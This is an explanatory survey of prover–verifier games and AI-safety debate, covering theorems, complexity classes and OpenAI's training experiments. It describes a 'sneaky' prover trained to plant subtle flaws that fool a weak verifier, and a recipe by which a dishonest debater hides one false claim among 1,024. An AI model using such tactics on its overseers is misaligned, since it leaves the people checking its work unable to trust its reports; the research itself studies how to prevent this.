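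To state the two properties formally, let *x* be a problem and *z* a solution. Correctness, *c(x, z)*, is 1 if the final answer in *z* is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier's score, *v(x, z)*, lies between 0 and 1. The helpful prover's solution to *x* is *h(x)* and the sneaky prover's is *s(x)*.

- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, *c(x, h(x))* = 1 and *v(x, h(x))* = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover *p* in the given class and every problem *x*, if *c(x, p(x))* = 0, then *v(x, p(x))* = 0.

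The verifier suffers a loss whenever its score differs from the correctness of the solution, and no loss when the two match. Helpful and sneaky solutions count equally:

verifier's utility = −½ × (average loss on helpful solutions) − ½ × (average loss on sneaky solutions)

The prover's reward, *r(v, q)*, depends on the verifier's score *v* and on *q*, which is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 otherwise. The prover's total reward is the average over the two roles:

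prover's reward = ½ × (average *r* in the helpful role) + ½ × (average *r* in the sneaky role)

The reward can take many forms, but it has to meet two conditions:

- **Role before score:** any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that does not, so *r(v₁, 1)* > *r(v₂, 0)* for all scores *v₁* and *v₂*.
- **Higher scores earn more:** if two solutions both fit the role, the one with the higher score earns more, so *r(v₁, 1)* > *r(v₂, 1)* whenever *v₁* > *v₂*.

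The reward *r* = *q*(1 + *v*) meets both conditions. A solution that fits the role earns between 1 and 2, and any other solution earns nothing. Without the 1, the reward would be *qv*, and a sneaky prover facing a perfectly sound verifier would earn 0 whether its solution was wrong or correct, so it would have no reason to keep testing the verifier.

In their Theorem 1, Kirchner and colleagues allow any deterministic prover, meaning one that always gives the same solution to the same problem. They conclude that the game is at a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the verifier as leader, exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The theorem covers a wider range of losses and rewards than the Toronto theorem.

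### How the proof works

The proof has to show that completeness and soundness lead to an equilibrium, and that an equilibrium guarantees completeness and soundness.

Suppose the verifier and the helpful prover already have both properties. When asked for the age of Shawna's father, the helpful prover answers 45 and gets the maximum score of 1. The sneaky prover gives a wrong answer, say 36, and scores 0. Any other wrong solution would also score 0, because the verifier is sound, and a correct one would score even lower, because the sneaky prover's role is to be wrong. The verifier has scored everything correctly, so its loss is zero. No player can do better by changing strategy, so the game is at an equilibrium.

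To prove the converse, Kirchner and colleagues start with an equilibrium at which the verifier's loss is zero. The helpful prover's answer to every problem must be correct, because otherwise the prover could increase its reward by switching to a correct one. The verifier must give each of these answers a score of 1, because a lower score would make its loss positive. Completeness therefore holds.

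Suppose the verifier were not sound and gave a positive score to some wrong solution, say the one that ends in 75. Because the verifier's loss is zero, it scores the sneaky prover's current solution correctly. If that solution is wrong and gets 0, the sneaky prover can earn more by switching to 75, which gets a higher score. If it is correct and gets 1, the sneaky prover can still earn more by switching, because its role is to give wrong solutions. Either way, this can't be an equilibrium, so the verifier must be sound.

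The argument about 75 shows what the sneaky prover contributes. If a convincing wrong solution exists, a perfect sneaky prover will find it, and the verifier will incur a loss.

### A numerical example

Cross-entropy is a common choice for the verifier's loss. If the verifier gives a solution a score of *v*, the loss is −ln *v* when the solution is correct and −ln(1 − *v*) when it is incorrect. The loss is therefore small when the score is close to the truth, and it grows quickly as the verifier becomes confidently wrong.

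Suppose the verifier scores the helpful prover's correct solution 0.9 and the sneaky prover's incorrect solution 0.6. Its losses are −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92, which average 0.51. With the reward *r* = *q*(1 + *v*), the prover earns 1.9 in the helpful role and 1.6 in the sneaky role, an average of 1.75. If further training lowers the sneaky solution's score to 0.1, the verifier's average loss falls to about 0.11 and the prover's average reward falls to 1.5.

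| Situation | Helpful, correct | Sneaky, incorrect | Verifier's loss | Prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sneaky solution is fairly convincing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 1.75 |
| The verifier learns to doubt that solution | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.50 |
| The sneaky prover finds a better one | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.80 |
| The verifier is complete and sound | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| The verifier can't tell the two apart | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.50 |

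A verifier that commits first has to guard against the highest-scoring wrong solution the prover could find, not just the one the prover is currently writing. Suppose the verifier has learned to give a low score to the solution that ends in 36. If the sneaky prover then finds the one that ends in 75, and the verifier gives it 0.7, the verifier is worse off than it was at the start.

The prover's average reward is a poor guide to progress. It is 1.5 whether the verifier is perfect, nearly right about both solutions, or unable to tell them apart. The verifier's loss differs across the three cases.

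The two sides also share an interest. If the correct solution's score rises from 0.9 to 1, the verifier's loss falls and the prover's reward goes up. Debate is a zero-sum game, so its players share no such interest.

### Correct or checkable

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that OpenAI's definition of completeness mixes checkability with correctness. A prover might solve nine problems out of ten and explain all nine clearly enough for the verifier to accept them. Its correct solutions are all easy to check, but it isn't complete in OpenAI's sense because it didn't solve the tenth problem. A prover that solved all ten but explained one badly would also be incomplete, in its case because a correct solution was hard to check.

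Kim and Lee, of KAIST in South Korea, define completeness more narrowly, requiring only that the verifier accept the solution whenever the prover's answer is correct. They treat correctness as a separate property. They argue that this is more realistic because a model can be wrong about some problems and still give checkable solutions to others.

The original definition does combine two things, probably because the Toronto game was moved to open-ended problems. The Toronto prover always argues that the answer is yes, so it has to find evidence but never has to choose an answer. OpenAI's helpful prover has to find the answer as well as justify it.

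A prover that gets every problem wrong satisfies the narrower definition, because the verifier never has a correct solution to reject. Kim and Lee avoid this by training one model to give correct answers, then another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. They prove that this game is in equilibrium exactly when the rewritten solutions keep the original answers and the new versions of completeness and soundness hold.

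The distinction matters for the legibility tax because a single model that has to both find answers and make them checkable might lose accuracy from combining those goals rather than from checkability itself.

### Where the weak judge disappears

Kirchner and colleagues do not justify the step in their proof that sets the verifier's loss at equilibrium to zero. Kim and Lee, whose proof is similar, explain that the verifier can reach zero loss by being "a perfect classifier", which scores every correct solution 1 and every incorrect one 0. Since the verifier chooses first, it will pick a zero-loss strategy if one is available.

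Kim and Lee also correct a small error. Kirchner and colleagues mention only a score of 0 when they consider how a correct solution might fail to score 1. Zero loss also rules out scores between 0 and 1, so the theorem still holds.

The perfect classifier is a bigger problem. It has to accept even the bare answer "45", and with no steps to check, it can do that only by working out the answer itself. A classifier that can do this doesn't need the prover's help. It would give "45" the same score as a full explanation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the helpful prover will show its work.

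If a perfect classifier isn't available, the game can settle at an equilibrium where the verifier is neither complete nor sound. Suppose a weak verifier can't distinguish a neat solution that ends in 45 from an equally neat one that ends in 75, and has to give every solution the same score. Its best choice is 0.5, as in the last row of the table. The helpful prover still gives the correct solution and the sneaky prover a wrong one, because each always earns more by fitting its role. No player can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

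A milder assumption would rescue the theorem, namely that one of the verifier's possible strategies rejects every wrong solution and accepts at least one correct solution to each problem. Such a verifier could accept only solutions written in short steps that it can follow, and reject even correct solutions that skip steps. The helpful prover would then have a reason to write out the steps, the sneaky prover could not get a wrong solution accepted, and the verifier's loss would be zero. This assumption is close to the one Anil and colleagues make in the Toronto game, and it allows for a verifier that can't solve the problems alone.

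But this version assumes that a weak verifier can reliably check every problem. Anyone hoping to use the method on problems beyond human ability would want to know whether that is true, but they can't learn this from the theorem.

### From perfect play to trained models

The proof relies heavily on the freedom to choose any deterministic mapping. This freedom lets Kirchner and colleagues change a prover's solution to one problem and leave all its other solutions alone, which is rarely possible with a neural network. It also makes soundness extremely demanding, because the verifier has to reject every possible wrong solution. They acknowledge that real language models respond with some randomness and can represent only some of the possible mappings, so their experiments don't match the theorem's assumptions exactly. Some of the rewards they used in practice also don't meet the theorem's two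 conditions.

Getting close to zero loss also guarantees much less than reaching it. An average loss of exactly zero rules out errors on any problem that could come up. Suppose instead that a verifier scores everything perfectly except on one problem in 1,000, where it gives the sneaky prover's wrong solution 0.99. Its average loss is only about 0.002, even though the sneaky prover fools it almost completely on those problems.

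*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) examines this gap between average and worst-case performance. Hammond and Adam-Day work at Oxford, and OpenAI helped fund their research. They proved that if the Toronto game allows a wider range of strategies, reaching an equilibrium can be neither necessary nor sufficient for checking proofs reliably, even when a reliable method exists. They say OpenAI's experiments use the same kind of exchange, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Their result shows that theorems like Theorem 1 can fail when their assumptions are relaxed, but it does not contradict Theorem 1 itself, which keeps the provers deterministic and uses a different verifier task.

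Hammond and Adam-Day base both players' losses on the verifier's worst errors instead of its average error, and let the verifier and prover exchange several messages. With the verifier as leader, the game's approximate equilibria again correspond to reliable proof systems. The difficulty is now in training, since a limited set of examples may not include the problem on which the verifier does worst.

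Finding a Stackelberg equilibrium is hard because training the verifier requires accounting for how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier's weights. Hammond and Adam-Day note that the standard calculation is intractable for a large prover. Other methods approximate it with less computation, but some can fail to converge. Anil and colleagues had the same difficulty with much smaller networks, so they looked for Nash equilibria instead and then attacked the resulting verifiers to test their robustness.

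Kirchner and colleagues train the two models in turns, hoping to get near a local equilibrium, where neither model can improve by making small changes. They acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently. Even at a local equilibrium, a sneaky prover might have learned to make one kind of mistake convincingly without ever trying another that would fool the verifier more easily.

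## How the game differs from debate in theory

If debaters had unlimited computing power, debate could settle far harder questions than OpenAI's game. Most of that advantage disappears with real models, whose computing power is limited. Debate may still save the judge a lot of time, because an opponent can point to the one step that needs checking.

### What the judge reads

Kirchner and colleagues first compare their game to a single-turn simultaneous debate, in which each side writes one argument without seeing the other's and the judge reads both. But they consider the game closer to consultancy, because the verifier never sees the helpful and sneaky solutions together.

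In a simultaneous debate about the age of Shawna's father, the judge would see one solution that ends in 45 and another that ends in 75. Even a judge who couldn't spot the error would know that at least one solution was wrong, and could look for the first line where they differ. In the prover–verifier game, the verifier sees only one of them and has to notice the wrong multiplier without a second solution for comparison.

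Kirchner and colleagues train the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, so that it learns to score the correct one higher. It still scores each solution separately, so it has no second solution for comparison when it judges a new one.

| | Debate | OpenAI's game |
|---|---|---|
| Who addresses the judge | Two debaters | One prover, in either role |
| Number of turns | Several, up to a limit | One |
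| Does the judge see both sides? | Yes | No |
| Who decides which side to argue | The debaters | The developers, who assign the role |
| How the judge learns | A person judges, or a model that imitates people's verdicts | The verifier trains on labelled solutions in every round |
| Ground-truth labels | Not required | Required for training both models |

The judge in a debate can also be a trained model. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too scarce for people to judge every debate, so they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts. This model learns what people would decide, including their mistakes, while OpenAI's verifier learns which answers are correct. The verifier could therefore become better than people at spotting errors, but only if somebody knows the answers to the training problems.

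Kirchner and colleagues suggest changes that would narrow several of these differences. In a "mind-changing" game, the prover would argue alternately that an answer is true and that it is false, in one conversation. The verifier would then see both sides, though from the same model. Where labels are missing, they suggest relying on signals such as whether different solutions agree. A game with both changes would look much more like debate.

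### Proofs, debates and complexity classes

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems into complexity classes by the time or memory needed to solve them or check their answers. Irving and colleagues used these classes to estimate how hard a problem a weak judge could supervise. They put no limit on the models' computing power, but they replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as feasible, while exponential time, which can double with each extra digit in the question, quickly becomes impractical.

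A judge who gets no help can answer the questions in the class P. If a model gives the judge a piece of evidence, called a witness, the judge can answer the questions in the class NP. For example, 7 is a witness that 91 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. In symbols, the answer is yes if ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some witness *x* makes the judge *H* accept the question *q*.

Kirchner and colleagues say their training is most similar to learning to verify problems in NP. The prover's solution acts as the witness, and the verifier reads it and decides whether to accept it.

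If the checker can use randomness and accept a small risk of error, the class becomes MA, for Merlin, the wizard who supplies the proof, and Arthur, the king who checks it. When the answer is yes, there must be a witness that Arthur accepts with probability above two-thirds. When it is no, his chance of accepting any given witness must be below one-third. He can make errors as rare as he likes by repeating the check and taking a majority vote. Randomness helps when a false proof must contain many errors. If at least a third of its lines are wrong, a checker who reads ten lines at random has less than a 2% chance of missing every error.

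Debate adds replies from an opponent. With one statement from each side, Alice wins if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that she can make a statement *x* that the judge will accept whatever reply *y* Bob gives. Irving and colleagues illustrate longer exchanges with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each new turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponential time.

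Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a short debate can settle an enormous calculation. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. A judge would need more than 10³⁰ tests to check every number. In the debate, Alice also says how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, chooses that half. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after about 100 halvings only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

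Cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, extends debate to the class NEXP. Proofs in this class can be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read. But the copy has no information about which part of the proof is in dispute, so the opponent needs consistent answers for every part.

| Class | What a judge with limited time can do | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
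| P | Work out the answer alone | No help |
| NP | Check a proof short enough to read | One message from a prover |
| MA | Check such a proof using randomness, with a small risk of error | One message and a randomised checker |
| PSPACE | Settle a question by following one line of an argument too long to read | Debate with unlimited debaters |
| NEXP | Hold a debater to a proof too long to write out | The same, with cross-examination |

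Each class contains all those above it. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues present the classes only as analogies and don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. They wanted to show that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit what the models can safely do.

### An argument with a hidden flaw

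In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. A debater with unlimited computing power always knows, but no real debater would if the numbers were long enough. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters can exploit this limit. In the obfuscated arguments problem, both debaters know that a conclusion is false and that the long argument for it contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

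One example of the problem is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes, has any prime factors other than itself. Factoring the number is extremely hard, but showing that it isn't prime is easy.

The honest debater runs a standard test showing that RSA-2048 is not prime, then defends the test with a two-step proof. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test's "not prime" results are always correct. The dishonest debater also argues in two steps, claiming that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, and chooses X so that the two claims seem about equally likely to be true.

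The honest debater knows that at least one of those claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably tell could use that ability to narrow down the factors. The dishonest debater then claims that the honest proof must also contain a wrong step that is impossible to identify. However far the judge follows either argument, one debater is sure of the next claim and the other says it has a small chance of being wrong. That claim is always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one.

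Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in practice. The honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring, so failing to find the mistake is weak evidence that the dishonest argument is sound. They worry more about arguments that look just like honest ones, and give a recipe for making such arguments.

Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is wrong. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim is wrong.

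The debater can split each claim again using another uncertain statement. To defend A, for example, the debater picks B and claims that "B implies A" and that "(B implies A) implies A". Splitting both claims this way gives four, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

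Barnes and Christiano report that they could build arguments of this kind, in ordinary language, for all the physics questions they were studying. Length alone doesn't distinguish these arguments from honest ones, which were also long. They mapped out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

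A reader of their report suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument had this suspicious structure. The reply was that an expert may be suspicious because they have solved many similar problems and sense that one approach will get messy. That may be a good reason to distrust the argument, but it is hard to defend step by step to a layperson.

### What limited debaters can guarantee

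Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. In terms of complexity classes, if the debaters run in polynomial time, "we can only trust conclusions in MA". They had hoped that debate would support conclusions in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination.

MA is also the class for a single written proof and a randomised checker. In this analogy, debate between limited debaters guarantees no more than a single checkable proof, which is what OpenAI's helpful prover learns to write. This comparison with the game is an inference from two separate claims. Barnes and Christiano's report predates the first proposal of prover–verifier games for neural networks, and Kirchner and colleagues neither cite it nor discuss the obfuscated arguments problem.

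Barnes and Christiano come close to describing the game. They point out that a complicated debate is unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check every step. Both debaters can write out their entire proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human can look for flaws. If that model were instead trained on labelled solutions and read one proof at a time, the setup would be much like OpenAI's.

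Complexity classes don't distinguish a ten-line proof from a million-line one, as long as proof length grows polynomially with the length of the question, but the difference is crucial for a human judge. OpenAI's verifier has to read the whole proof, whereas debaters can direct the judge to a single line. Two methods can therefore support the same class of conclusions while requiring very different amounts of the judge's time.

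Obfuscated arguments limit what debate can guarantee, but debate could still usually reach the truth if models rarely discovered them. The game's guarantee depends on a verifier that can reliably check every solution, which Theorem 1 doesn't establish.

Labels give the game some protection against hidden flaws during training. If the sneaky prover writes a long solution that ends in the wrong answer, the developers can mark it wrong even if nobody can find the mistake, and the verifier can learn to distrust similar solutions. Without labels, nobody could tell the verifier that such a solution was wrong. Grade-school problems take only a few steps, so they hardly test this protection.

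### Checking one step of many

Brown-Cohen and colleagues focused on the judge's workload. In their doubly efficient debate, an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. They give the example of training a model to write legal contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Someone has to make sure every passage is right, but paying an expert to read a whole contract for one training label would be very expensive.

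In a simple version of debate, one model writes out its reasoning and the other points to a step it thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning gets. Even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, the honest one can win without doing much more work than the problem requires. For a calculation that takes *T* steps and uses *S* units of memory, the honest debater's work grows roughly as *T* log *T* and the judge's as *S* log *T*.

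"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. The debaters predict these answers from what they have learned about people, so people spend time only on the judge's questions. The opposing debater also stays in use after training. No person takes part at that stage, and the system accepts the first model's answer unless the second points out a flaw. OpenAI's helpful prover has no such critic once training ends.

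Doubly efficient debate mostly works within the limit that Barnes and Christiano described. Its most important cases are problems whose solutions people could verify with a long but polynomial series of judgements. These problems are the counterparts of NP and MA when the checker can consult the oracle, and debate reduces the number of judgements they require to a constant.

Obfuscation does less damage here because the steps follow a set procedure, so the honest debater can repeat each one and find the other model's mistake. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater could write out the test for primes as steps like these, but the dishonest debater couldn't do the same for the claim that there is no factor below X, because dividing by every candidate would take far too long.

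Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a key limitation of doubly efficient debate is that the models must be able to justify their answers in steps that people could judge correctly with enough care. Barnes and Christiano were most worried about knowledge that a model picks up from patterns in data and can't break down into such steps, and doubly efficient debate doesn't solve that problem.

### Estimating instead of locating

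*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses the hidden flaw directly. In earlier versions of debate, one debater splits a question into smaller ones and answers them all, and the opponent has to pick out a wrong answer. In the new version, the opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each answer is to be right. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that question.

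In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the dishonest debater's two claims a probability of about 50%. To exploit this, the prover would have to know which estimate was too low. That requires knowing the factors, which neither the prover nor the estimator knows. The estimates only need to be computationally indistinguishable from the truth, which means that no efficient method can tell the two apart.

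The estimates will still contain small errors. If one of *q* answers is wrong and nobody can tell which, the estimator does best by lowering every probability slightly. If the prover hides a flaw this way again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/*q*². With 32 answers per round, that limit is about one in a thousand.

The guarantee therefore assumes stability, meaning that the answer to the main question must not depend on such tiny differences in probability. The argument with 1,024 claims violates this assumption. An estimator who can't find the false claim gives each claim a probability of about 99.9%. A judge who treated the claims as independent would then put the chance that all of them are true at about 37%, although the real chance is zero because one claim is false.

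An honest prover must therefore find a stable argument, meaning one that can tolerate small errors. If one exists, the honest prover can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. This solves the problem Barnes and Christiano raised for questions that have stable arguments, but it doesn't show that hard questions usually have them. Mathematical proofs often aren't stable, since one false lemma can ruin them.

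### Doing without the opponent

A judge can go beyond a single written proof without a debate. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge who can ask one computationally unlimited prover a series of random questions can also settle every problem in PSPACE. OpenAI's game stays near NP partly because its verifier reads one message and can't ask questions about it. Kirchner and colleagues note that allowing more exchanges would turn the game into an interactive proof of this kind.

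Shamir's theorem applies to problems with an exact mathematical definition, but it does not hold in general when the calculation depends on a black box such as human judgement. Irving and colleagues' result for debate still holds in that case, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues have two provers compete.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, looked for methods that need only one prover. They object that debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. But they acknowledge Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's proof that no single-prover method can work for every calculation of this kind. If the black box's answers are random and the result depends on all of them, the judge has to check every one.

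Chen and colleagues found two exceptions. One is a robust calculation, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers change. The judge can then check a random sample of the answers. If the calculation tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, one of their methods needs on the order of 100 checks, however many answers the calculation uses. That method protects only against provers limited to polynomial time. Chen and colleagues argue that calculations based on human judgement should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes. Developers could ask several people the same question and use the majority answer.

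The other exception is a black box whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, for which a single check is enough. Human judgement is unlikely to follow such a polynomial, but a standard technique can convert a database into this form.

Barnes and Christiano had already considered robust arguments, which fail only if they contain many flaws, and thought a judge could trust them. Most grade-school solutions aren't robust, since one wrong multiplier changes the father's age from 45 to 75. OpenAI's verifier can still check them because it reads every line. If a solution were too long to read, the judge would need either a robust argument or an opponent to point out the wrong line.

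### Debate as a prover–verifier game

Hammond and Adam-Day define prover–verifier games broadly enough to include debate. In their definition, the verifier's goal is to reach the right answer, which it can't find alone. Any of the provers could find it, but their goals don't fully match the verifier's. Methods that fit this definition differ in how many provers they use and who can send messages to whom.

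The Toronto game has one prover who sends one message, so it can decide problems in NP. Its guarantee requires a verifier that is never fooled, whereas interactive proofs get much of their power from allowing a small risk of error. Debate has two competing provers and many messages, which lets it decide problems in PSPACE. A single prover who exchanges many messages with the verifier can also reach PSPACE. Two provers who share a goal but can't talk to each other can reach NEXP, because the verifier can compare their answers.

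Hammond and Adam-Day group OpenAI's game with the Toronto game, but in one respect it is closer to another method in their framework, the Merlin–Arthur classifier, which they place in MA. In that method, a helpful or an unhelpful prover, picked at random, sends the evidence, and the verifier doesn't know which one sent it. The same is true in OpenAI's game, except that the verifier scores solutions instead of classifying images. In both methods, the verifier has to decide after a single message.

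Hammond and Adam-Day also compared several methods experimentally. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of about ten points had the same structure. When it could exchange several messages with one prover, it learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly. Debate, the Toronto game and the version with two cooperating provers brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which the verifier can solve easily by picking a random point in one network and asking the prover for its match in the other. In the Toronto game the verifier can't ask questions, and with two provers this strategy is harder to learn.

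The other task was to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had inserted a bug into half of the programs. It also served as the verifier, and the larger GPT-4o served as the prover. After eight rounds of training, every method was modestly more accurate than a verifier trained without a prover. The versions with several messages and either one prover or two cooperating provers gained the most, around 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test problem ten times and counted the problems that the verifier got wrong all ten times. The version with two cooperating provers had the fewest of these.

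The comparison with debate depended on how Hammond and Adam-Day trained the models. At first the verifier in debate rejected too many programs, and training only on the examples it had judged correctly made this worse. They then replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true labels. This change reduced the worst-case failures of every method, and debate did particularly well. It also greatly improved the average accuracy of the verifier trained without a prover, which makes it harder to attribute the earlier gains to the provers.

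The experiment covered only one form of debate, and its training on the programming task was simpler than the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used. The bugs were also small, with a median change of seven characters. An opponent could point to a bug like that, so the experiment doesn't show how any of these methods would perform when nobody can find the flaw.

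## The training experiments

In OpenAI's experiments, checkability training made a small verifier steadily harder to fool and kept the large prover's solutions readable. However, the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it could have by training for correct answers alone. Nobody has isolated how much the sneaky role contributed, and nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated the work at a similar scale. Experiments with trained debaters suggest that an opponent can protect a weak judge without labels, provided the opponent doesn't learn to exploit the judge.

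### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues chose both models from the GPT-4 family. According to OpenAI, the prover used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. Both models then received light training on mathematics, including human-written proofs.

The problems came from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 more that they generated with ChatGPT and validated, so that they would not run short of training problems. They split the enlarged set at random into two halves, one to train the prover and the other to train the verifier.

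Each round trains the verifier first and then the prover. The verifier learns from a set of solutions that is half correct and half incorrect. In the first round, the prover's starting version writes all of these after seeing two worked examples, and the incorrect ones are its natural mistakes. In later rounds, solutions from each new prover replace some of the old ones, so the total stays the same. Misleading solutions from earlier provers remain in the set, so later verifiers still learn to reject them.

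Both models return to their original weights at the start of every round. The last verifier therefore gets no more training than the first, so if it is harder to fool, the reason is the different set of solutions it learned from.

The verifier's score, *V*, can be any number, unlike the score between 0 and 1 in the theory. For a correct solution *z₁* and an incorrect solution *z₂* to the same problem, the verifier's loss is:

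loss = −ln σ(*V*(*z₁*) − *V*(*z₂*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The loss is about 0.31 if the solution that ends in 45 scores one point more than the one that ends in 75, and about 1.31 if it scores one point less. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, Kirchner and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to keep them centred near zero. In early tests, cross-entropy led to much the same training dynamics.

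In both roles, the prover receives instructions to explain every step in detail. In the sneaky role, it is also told that it is in a "dishonest mode" and should include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid. The prover then learns by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing.

### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. One, which they call signed relative convincingness, depends on *V′*, a solution's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. If *V′* is positive, the prover gets *V′* when the solution fits its role and −*V′* when it doesn't. If *V′* is zero or negative, the prover gets −1 either way.

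Correctness-gated convincingness is a simpler reward. The prover earns *V* for a solution that fits its role and −2 for any other, which is lower than almost any score the verifier gives. The remaining reward is *V* alone, with no roles, so the prover gains only by convincing the verifier.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the problem about Shawna's father, with scores that average zero. The signed and gated rewards depend on which role it was playing:

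| Solution | Score | Signed, helpful | Signed, sneaky | Gated, helpful | Gated, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Correct but hard to follow | −0.4 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Wrong but plausible | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −2 | 0.6 |
| Wrong and obviously so | −1.4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.4 |

The gated reward meets both conditions of Theorem 1, as long as no score falls below −2. The signed reward breaks the condition that solutions that fit the role always earn more than those that don't. For example, in the table, a helpful prover loses 0.6 for a wrong but plausible solution and 1 for a correct one that is hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately chose this reward to put being convincing ahead of fitting the role.

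The signed reward worked best. With the gated reward, the sneaky prover can avoid the −2 penalty by giving any wrong solution, even an unconvincing one. Its accuracy fell quickly, while its wrong solutions became convincing more slowly. If the verifier is improving, each new sneaky prover should need more training to fool it. Under the gated reward, the number of training steps needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

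Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had developed different writing styles. If most sneaky solutions opened with the same odd phrase, for example, a verifier could classify its training data correctly by looking for that phrase, without checking the calculations. The next sneaky prover could then fool it by leaving the phrase out.

The researchers trained a very small model, the discriminator, to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones, which let them measure how different the two roles were. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random helpful solution and a random sneaky one in the right order, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With the signed reward, the score came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

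This fits the explanation about style, but the signed reward could also produce the same pattern. A sneaky prover that can't fool the verifier gets −1 for each wrong solution that scores below average, but a much smaller penalty for a correct solution that scores slightly above average. It may therefore get more reward by writing correct solutions, which would be hard for a discriminator to tell from the helpful prover's because the two would differ little.

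The comparison also favoured the signed reward, because the researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for that reward and then used the same mixture with the gated one. They acknowledge that better settings might have helped the gated reward.

### Accurate but unreadable

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting prover without a verifier. They rewarded the prover whenever a program confirmed its final answer, and the rest of the solution hardly affected the reward.

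This prover became more accurate than the helpful prover did in checkability training. But its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. At about 8,000 training steps, its accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length. People checking the solutions under time pressure made more mistakes as training went on.

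The researchers could have stopped training the baseline earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read. But they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop, and a reward based only on final answers can't guide that choice.

Developers now train many models to reason with rewards of this kind, so it matters whether the result holds beyond grade-school maths. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared more than 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models. A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its answer. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each trace and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer.

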